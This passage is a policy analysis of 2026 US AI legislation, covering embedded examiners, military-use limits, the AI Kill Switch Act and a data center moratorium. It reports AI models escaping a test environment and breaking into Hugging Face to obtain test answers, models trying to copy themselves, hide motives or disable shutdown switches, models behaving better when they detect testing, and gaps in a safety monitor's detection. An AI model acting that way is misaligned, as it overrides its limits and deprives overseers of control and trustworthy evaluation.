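Warner would go further and make reporting voluntary. He pointed to aviation, where companies share problems before they become disasters. But airlines and pilots must also report serious accidents, so aviation is a better example of combining voluntary and mandatory reporting than of relying on voluntary reporting alone.

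### Examiners inside the companies

An examiner who works inside a company can see how it trains a model and what it does with the model before release. In September 2026, Schiff supported the use of such examiners, calling "truly independent monitors" one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He wanted a law requiring them at every company.

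*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a plan from November 2026, proposes that federal agencies agree on a scale of AI hazard levels and publish it within six months. The scale would resemble those for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with required protections at each level. Teams of federal examiners, with full access to models and facilities, would then check whether a company's protections matched the hazard. They would have no say over business decisions or what a chatbot may talk about. The plan cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing its own inspectors in contractors' factories. That is a fair precedent for access, but an inspector can check a missile part against an existing specification, and AI examiners would have no equivalent until the hazard scale was ready.

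By early December 2026, House members had two competing plans for outside examination that differed on who should do it. Jacobs, Utah Republican Celeste Maloy and Virginia Democrat Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself, and Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes", according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Under the fuller draft that followed about two weeks later, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally, as well as before release. A company would also be liable if its model took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

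The draft gives unusual powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department. The center could require a company to correct course during development by keeping to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it uses, and by maintaining a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The draft is still a safeguard, since development continues by default, but a growth limit set close to zero would be hard to distinguish from a pause.

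The FRONTIER Act would rely on private examiners. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the first version in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, with more duties at each tier. Developers in the top tier would have to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would have access to unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

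The verifiers would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This would be hard to calculate, and the standard may be permissive. If a company expects its model to cure several diseases, the benefits could outweigh a fairly large chance of disaster, and the cures may not reach the people who bear the risk.

By December 4, Trahan had revised the bill, dropping the July version's limits on state laws. Obernolte was not formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking. Hashim and colleagues consider Trahan's bill the least prescriptive of the main bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but say its biggest weakness is that most of its requirements would take effect only after 18 months. The White House was moving faster, and one of its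 bodies, the SI Force, had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

### Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance

Limits on use can apply to the customer rather than the developer, as in the 2026 dispute over the US military's use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted unrestricted access to AI companies' technology. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. In March the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that threatens its business with the government and defense contractors. Some Republicans also objected, including Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who called the treatment of Anthropic "sophomoric", according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*.

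Senate Democrats responded by drafting their own limits. Kelly thought it reasonable for a contractor to distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable military uses of its technology. Schiff hoped to attach his proposal to the annual defense authorization act, which Congress has to pass in some form. On June 8, 2026, he introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* reported that the bill would set rules and oversight for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for surveillance systems that use AI.

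A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied its AI. Anthropic's contract terms cannot do this, because if one company refuses to supply AI for a purpose, the Pentagon can look for another that will. The best argument against Anthropic's position is that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. A law would answer that objection, because Congress clearly has the authority to make such decisions.

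Writing the limits is harder than agreeing on them. A system that shoots down incoming missiles may have only seconds to react, so requiring a person to approve every shot could make it useless. Approval can also become a formality if an officer has to confirm hundreds of targets chosen by a machine. A model that summarizes intelligence reports can just as easily sort through millions of Americans' phone records, and testing the model would not reveal which the government was doing. A limit on surveillance therefore has to apply to the data and the purpose.

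Warner's framework proposed a process to verify that AI models cannot generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and he wanted to stop the federal government from buying any that fail. This limit is simpler because such material has no legitimate use for Congress to weigh against the harm. It is unclear, though, whether a test can prove that a model cannot generate something.

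### Small firms, weak tests and captured regulators

Most of these bills avoid much of the harm to small companies that opponents of AI regulation often warn about. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations on the kind of chip described earlier costs about $140 million, so a company above the threshold is not a small business in the usual sense. A statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, similarly argued that rules tied to large research investments leave smaller innovators free to build.

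Moran's bill could cover a company that only modifies someone else's model, even if the fine-tuning costs little, as long as the change pushes it over a threshold. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, could leave out companies that spend heavily on AI. Its middle tier begins at $1 billion in AI spending over three years, but only for companies with more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned $40 million would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety plan, however powerful its model was.

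A more serious objection is that the tests are weak. A test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but it can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a better prompt or a new tool might bring it out. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The 2025 bill calls for "blind" evaluations where feasible. If this means that the evaluators don't know whose model they are testing, it would reduce favoritism but would not stop the model from detecting the test.

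This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but testing is still worthwhile because officials can learn from a failure. It also strengthens the case for combining tests with incident reports and examiners, who can look at training records and real use, where a model is less likely to detect that it is being evaluated. The objection is strongest against licensing, because a license turns an unreliable result into official approval, and the public may trust the model more than it should.

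Critics on the left worry more that the industry will write the rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has repeatedly warned that these companies' agendas could shape federal policy. Evidence for this came in October 2026, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. King & Spalding also cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed a regulatory model based on FINRA, the body through which the brokerage industry regulates itself.

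Capture can also happen after a law passes. Private verifiers depend on the companies that hire them, and government examiners who spend years in one company's offices may come to see things its way or hope for a job there. The July FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, took this as a sign that lawmakers had learned from the financial industry. A yearly report can expose the problem, but fixing it would mean stopping companies from choosing their own examiners, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors proposed.

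## Kill switches: the power to order a model shut down

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required AI companies to be able to switch off their largest models. SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the finished model and any modified versions, as long as the developer still controlled them. Wiener added the control condition after open-source developers objected that nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off their customers' models.

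The bill left the decision to the developer. Each company would have had to explain in its safety plan when it would shut a model down, and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have gone to court, but no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to its focus on the largest and most expensive models, saying that smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous and that the law could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, contains no shutdown requirement.

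Democrats in Congress said little about shutdown powers in 2025. At the June hearing on China, Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda talked about losing control of AI but did not propose letting officials order a model shut down. The closest federal proposal that year was Blumenthal and Hawley's testing bill, which would have fined a company for deploying a model without cooperating with the testers. The bill included no emergency power over a company that cooperated but whose model had started to cause harm. Two events in the summer of 2026 renewed attention to the subject.

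### The June directive and the July break-in

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

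The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also argued that withdrawing every model with such a narrow weakness would prevent all frontier developers from releasing new models. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored both models.

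The government never published its legal reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified a 2018 export control law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a license for a particular export. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called it the first known use of export controls of this kind. Export controls mainly govern who may receive a product, so they were poorly suited to a problem with what the product could do.

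The second event became public on July 16, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access, with some of their usual refusals relaxed. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models.

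The companies ended the incident themselves, without a government order. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion on its own systems, OpenAI's team separately noticed the unusual activity, and OpenAI later deactivated the prototype. Noticing the intrusion in time was harder than stopping it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gotten into outside systems during tests.

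### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks.

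The bill applies to models developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the technology to outsiders, through an online service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company has to meet both the cost and revenue tests, although some press reports joined them with "or". A company that earns $10 billion from a model that cost $50 million to train would be exempt. A new company whose first model began earning large sums in March would also be exempt until the following January.

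CISA would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would need to watch chip prices, because as computing gets cheaper, companies can train more powerful models for less than $100 million.

A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider, but could leave out, milder steps such as slowing a model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. If officials had had the option of disabling one capability in June, they could have asked Anthropic to block only Fable 5's cybersecurity work.

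The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
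- The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires actual harm. The bill also defines loss of control more broadly than usual, because the model does not have to be hard to stop. If a company used a covered model to sell upgrades and it started giving refunds instead, that might qualify, even if an employee could switch it off within a minute. Ordering the model shut down everywhere would be absurd in that case, so the bill's requirement that any action be proportionate is important.

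### From the order to the fine

A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Secretary would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The text would not require officials to try a milder step before a harsher one, although Lieu describes the process as restricting first and shutting down only when nothing less will do.

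After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, with an on-site inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and a request left unanswered would count as denied. If an order arrived on a Monday morning and the company petitioned on Wednesday morning, its model could be offline until the next Monday while it waited for an answer. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days, and the text doesn't require it to petition the Secretary first. Courts can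 often suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, but even a mistaken shutdown would continue until the court did so.

The bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The maximum fine would be about 12% of daily revenue for a large laboratory that takes in $60 billion a year, or about $164 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, with $500 million a year in revenue, it would be almost 15 times daily revenue. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the model would take in more each day than the maximum fine.

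The fine alone might not deter the largest laboratories, especially since the department could impose it only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to enforce the order. That is a stronger threat, because executives who ignored a court order could be held in contempt.

One clause could seriously weaken the shutdown duty by excusing any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose kill switch fails in an emergency, as long as it repairs the switch in that time.

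### Hard cases

When the bill came out, Rep. Ted Lieu's office said it addressed the problems behind both the OpenAI incident and the action against Anthropic. But the text probably would not have given the Secretary clear authority in either case.

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the July break-in began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the test was still running.

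It is also unclear whether a model that pursues its developer's goal by unintended means counts as out of control. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the test, and they tried to do so in ways the company had not intended. In his August op-ed, Lieu wrote that the model "was just trying to finish its homework". The bill's examples of loss of control, such as altering safety restrictions without permission, suggest that unintended means are enough, but this should be settled before an emergency.

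The June case fits the text less well. Researchers had found a way to get a model to help with something its developer had tried to block. As far as anyone disclosed, the model had not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors, and nobody had reported deaths or major damage. The Secretary might stretch "loss of control" to cover a jailbreak, since a jailbroken model goes against its developer's instructions. Otherwise there would be no incident to justify an order. Misuse would clearly count only once it had killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. Lieu's op-ed describes a power over any model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the text requires that an incident has already happened.

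A laboratory may use its most capable model internally for months, perhaps to design the next one, before any customer sees it. If the laboratory sells nothing else, the bill does not apply. If it also sells an older model that meets both thresholds, it is unclear whether the bill covers the internal one. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to outsiders. But that condition is in the definition of a covered company, not in the definition of covered technology, so a company that qualifies because of one model might have to be able to shut down all its expensive ones. Congress could clarify this with one sentence.

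On August 6, 2026, Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). He called them "a difficult problem", because users can change them however they like. If a company published a model's weights and also sold access to it, the government might be able to shut down the company's own service, but downloaded copies would keep running, as would stolen ones. This gap in the bill's coverage grows as open-weight models improve, and officials were already debating what to do about Chinese ones, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, that were quickly catching up with American frontier models.

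A shutdown can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic warned in *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that businesses could suddenly lose a system they depend on. Suppose several hospitals use a model to flag urgent scans, a power company uses it to balance supply and demand, and the model then causes a covered incident at a bank. A complete shutdown would protect the bank's customers, but it would also slow diagnoses and force the power company to find a substitute on short notice.

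The bill partly deals with this. The Secretary would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and could require companies to have an earlier version ready. That can work, as it did in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed available and its customers could switch to them. But the hospitals might get no warning, and they could not petition for an exception because the bill gives that right only to the AI company. They would be safest with their own backup.

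### Recalls and brakes

In his op-ed of August 14, 2026, Lieu argued that a kill switch would treat AI like other powerful products. Factories, subways and jet skis have emergency stops. Federal agencies can remove contaminated food and hazardous toys from the market and order recalls of cars with serious defects. Lieu answered the charge that such a law would hold back innovation by saying that brakes "are what let cars go fast". He also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

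The comparison with recalls is the stronger half of the argument. A company that earns billions from a product has a reason to play down its dangers, and a recall law sets out in advance who decides and on what grounds. Recalling a hosted model would work much better than recalling a car, because the company can withdraw it from everyone at once. But a mistaken recall would also do more harm, because every user would lose the model immediately, while most owners can keep driving a recalled car until it is repaired.

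The comparison with brakes fits the company's technical ability to stop a model. It also explains why companies might welcome the bill, since a hospital or bank may trust an agent more if it knows someone can stop it. A government order is less like a brake, because the official who gives it does not operate the model and may learn of the danger late.

On CNBC, Lieu also compared the bill to crash testing, but the comparison fits poorly because a carmaker can crash-test a car before selling it, while the bill requires no tests before a model's release. He was clearer when he said, "We don't slow down how they build their models." Moran, his Republican partner, likewise said that AI would keep advancing and should. Their bill therefore does little to address the concerns of people who believe that the danger arises during training.

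### Political misuse

A president could use a shutdown power against companies they dislike. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) warned in the headline that the bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". The Secretary would have to determine that an incident had occurred and defend the order in court if the company sued. But the Secretary and the two officials the Secretary would consult all work for the president, and neither official could veto the order.

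Democrats had their own reason to worry because the Trump administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused some military uses of its technology. Just Security reported that when the June directive also applied to Anthropic, some observers suspected the government was targeting the company. The suspicion remained speculation, but the department's secrecy made it hard to dispel.

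Lieu responds that the government already has a crude way to take models offline, and that a law with defined triggers, reports to Congress and court review would be safer. Anthropic similarly supported, in its June statement, a power to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The existing power is a good reason to write a procedure, but the bill would not repeal or limit that export control power, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another private letter. Lieu's argument would be much stronger if the bill made its procedure the only one available for such emergencies.

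Foreign customers may worry about shutdowns whatever the procedure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. Other governments were becoming wary of Washington's control over models that their citizens use. The bill gives those users no say in a shutdown, but its published triggers would tell them what could cause one.

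### Orders that come too late

An AI agent can take thousands of actions in a few days, so it can do a great deal of damage in the 15 days a company would have to file its report. The Secretary could learn of an incident sooner from a victim or the press, but would still need time to establish what had happened, consult two other officials and draft an order.

In a fast emergency, a company's own controls matter far more than the government's power to order a shutdown. OpenAI rebuilt its response system after the July incident, according to Axios. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger shutdowns without a human decision.

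These controls work only if monitoring detects misbehavior. Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials, and reported the results with its risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor caught only 8 of the attacks in all ten trials and 20 in none. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results may not reflect how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehavior. They still suggest that a company with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

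A government order is more useful in a slower crisis, when a company knows about a problem and keeps selling the model anyway. Executives might judge the risk acceptable or fear losing customers to a rival. The case for the power therefore depends on how often companies would be unwilling to stop a dangerous model that they could stop. Neither event in the summer of 2026 tested this, since OpenAI deactivated its prototype without an order, and Anthropic disputed that its model was dangerous but complied the same day.

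### Systems that resist

A shutdown order works only if the company can carry it out. Semafor noted that a capable model might copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch, and that models had already been caught trying all three. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks, cited similar behavior in controlled tests as a reason to support the bill. Under the bill, sabotaging a shutdown would count as a covered incident, and the Secretary could respond by ordering a shutdown, but if the sabotage had worked, that order would fail for the same reason as the first attempt.

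Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, dismissed the discussion as a sign of "how nontechnical various people are". He said AI systems could not yet seize computers on their own and make themselves impossible to shut down, and he wanted lawmakers to require monitoring instead, Giella reported. He is right that monitoring has to come first, because people have to notice a problem before they can stop it. But because models cannot yet defeat a switch, engineers can still test one safely, which is a reason to build it now.

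Gottheimer, one of Lieu's co-chairs on the House Democratic AI commission, backed an approach closer to Gates's. His Stop Rogue AI Act, with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built them, and granting or revoking their access. Revoking access can work even if the model keeps running. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that similarly blocks the credentials an agent needs.

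The hardest system to stop would be one that had copied itself to computers its developer did not control. Large models already run on many machines at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with valid authorization. Such chips could cut off a model's computing power even after its developer had lost control of the software. For this to work, every country with access to cutting-edge chips would have to cooperate, and the mechanism would have to withstand sophisticated attacks.

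Lieu and Moran's bill does not go that far, and it does not explicitly require companies to practice a shutdown. CISA could investigate a company at any time, but the bill requires it to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. A yearly inspected drill would reveal a broken switch before anyone needed to use it. CISA might be able to require such drills in its rules without another vote in Congress.

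### How the companies and Trump responded

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment when the bill came out, according to the BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that he wanted more government policy on controlling AI development. He was speaking before the bill existed, so he was not endorsing it.

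Trump seemed at first to favor a kill switch. In an interview broadcast on April 15, 2026, he was asked whether the government should have safeguards on AI such as a kill switch, and he replied "There should be", according to Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026). In July, his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the OpenAI incident, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By early September, Trump was assuring people that there would always be "a little gear" to stop a robot.

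Trump was much less interested in new laws. On September 14, he dismissed the push for stronger guardrails and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. On September 29, after meeting AI executives, he called for "tremendous self-regulation", which Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026) treated as baffling. The same day, he dismissed fears about AI as a Democratic hoax, according to Leeman's *Trump Says Bill Gates Loves AI* (2026). None of these remarks was specifically about Lieu's bill. They are easier to reconcile if Trump wanted the ability to stop AI but did not want Congress to decide how he could use it, a reading that fits the June directive.

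Senate Republicans were divided too. On September 16, Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act on the Senate floor, which would have required developers to build in a way for humans to shut down their systems. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it and said the next day that regulating a whole industry in a single day would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Paul wanted to hear from people in the industry and debate the regulatory structure first. Lieu and Moran's bill had a more detailed structure but was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November.

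## A pause on building data centers

During a pause on data center construction, ChatGPT would keep running and OpenAI could train a successor on the machines it already had, but it could not use the extra machines it had planned for later models. Some politicians wanted a pause to slow AI down. Many more objected to the buildings' effects on electricity prices, water and land.

### Sanders's call in December 2025

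Sanders called for a national moratorium on data center construction on December 16, 2025. In a video, he said it would "give democracy a chance to catch up" and help spread the benefits of AI beyond the wealthiest people. He cited AI's effects on employment and on children's development but did not mention the climate, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). The environmental group Food & Water Watch had made the same demand in October, and its policy director told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people had mostly dismissed it without considering it.

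Most Democrats asked about Sanders's proposal rejected it, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*. Schatz wrote that he did not want a moratorium but agreed with Sanders that "we are sleepwalking past risks". Business Insider's *Bernie Sanders's AI data center pause isn't catching on in Congress yet* (2026) found two progressives in favor, Ilhan Omar of Minnesota and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. Mark Pocan of Wisconsin said Sanders was "pointing out the right problems" but that this Congress would not act. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who would lead the House bill a few months later, was undecided.

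Other Democrats focused on electricity costs instead. Axios' *Democrats target data centers in AI fight* (2025) reported that in the week of Sanders's video, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts began investigating technology companies' agreements with utilities, and that Van Hollen and Blumenthal signed her letter.

In a February 2026 statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders said local officials were right to worry about land, water and power. He also called for a pause because AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and because some experts feared it could "escape human control".

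### The moratorium bill

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, 2026. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, counts a site of any size as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each, the kind of dense equipment AI chips usually need. The definition might therefore cover a 5-megawatt building full of AI chips, and it would cover a 30-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer that only simulates the climate.

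From the day the bill became law, no construction or upgrading could "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites until the pause ended. The bill does not define upgrading. Because it counts server racks as part of a data center, replacing a hall of old chips with faster ones would probably count as upgrading. It is less clear whether a company could replace a single broken chip with a newer model.

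To end the pause, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release, so that the products are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from AI, through policies that prevent it from displacing them and through a public share in the companies' wealth.
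- New data centers do not raise consumers' electricity costs, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They must also create union jobs, and nearby communities must be able to reject them.

One of those laws would also have to say expressly that the moratorium was over. The bill has no expiry date.

These conditions are better understood as an opening demand in a negotiation than as literal requirements. Taken literally, they may be impossible to meet, since no statute can ensure that AI never displaces anyone. One Congress also cannot bind the next, so a later majority could lift the pause without meeting them.

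The moratorium bill's enforcement provisions are limited. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fines. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day. The moratorium bill would also restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The bill opens with several pages of findings, which explain its purpose but impose no duties. Almost all of them concern AI itself. They cite an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, that AI has a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity. They also quote a 2023 open letter on whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and a later call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The only mention of electricity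 concerns a Louisiana data center that will use three times as much as New Orleans.

The bill's findings are good evidence that prominent people are worried about AI, but weaker support for a pause on building data centers. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, which would pause development rather than construction. The bill also cites Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to slowing down. By the bill's own account, both wanted other countries to slow down too, but the bill would halt American construction regardless of what other countries did.

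Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The summary in her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers to "long-term economic and social stability" where the Senate text has "the future of humanity", but she mentioned "existential harm" in the same announcement.

### Whether a construction pause would make AI safer

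The sponsors presented their bill as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI", in the words of Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. For a halt in construction to have that effect and lead to safer AI, three things would have to be true:

1. AI progress depends on new computing capacity.
2. Stopping construction in the United States would slow that progress.
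3. The delay would give Congress leverage to pass rules.

AI companies could make a good deal of progress with the capacity they already have. A cluster of 25,000 chips could reach California's training threshold in under four months. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the cluster needs about 35 megawatts. Virginia alone had 11,275 megawatts of data centers operating at the end of 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation*. That is enough for more than 300 such clusters. Much of that capacity handles ordinary websites and business software, and the newest models probably take far more computation than the threshold. Still, a company short of chips could move some from answering customers to training. The pause might therefore bring customers higher prices or slower service well before it affected researchers.

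Better training methods would also let developers do more with the chips they already have. If the computation needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years the same chips could do what had once taken eight times as many. Researchers find these methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips, so a freeze would eventually slow this progress too. A pause would be more likely to slow AI's advance than to stop it, and its effect would probably be small at first and grow each year.

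The pause's effect would also depend on construction abroad. American companies could try to build data centers in Canada or the Persian Gulf, although the bill's export rule would make it hard to equip them with American hardware. Chinese companies could keep building in China.

The pause would not affect models that companies had already trained, so it would not help a teenager who confides in a chatbot today. A moratorium passed in March 2026 probably would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face that July either, because OpenAI already had the machines it needed to train and test the models.

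Some people who want AI development to stop still think construction is the wrong target. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argued that stopping AI is possible but requires targeting the chips. That makes sense, because a building can't train a model without chips, and a pause on construction wouldn't keep new chips out of existing buildings or foreign ones.

The argument that a pause would create leverage is stronger than it first looks. AI companies can currently keep building while Congress does nothing. Under a pause, every month without a law would cost them money, giving them a reason to support one. But they could instead lobby for a simple repeal of the pause, or agree to pay for their own electricity in the hope that Congress would drop the safety conditions.

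A Congress with enough votes to stop data center construction nationwide might also have enough to pass safety rules directly. Supporters could answer that lawmakers can agree to stop construction much sooner than they can agree on the details of a licensing system. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago and a possible presidential candidate, asked Axios, "A pause is fine — but then what?" He was thinking of the country's energy needs, but the question is just as hard for people worried about loss of control, because a pause helps only if people use the time to make AI safer.

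### Warner, China and the lost jobs

On the day Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill, Warner, whose state has the most data center capacity in the country, called a data center moratorium "idiocy". He argued that it "simply means China is going to move quicker" and that the idea of stuffing the genie back into the bottle was ridiculous, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the moratorium "China First", Latin Times reported.

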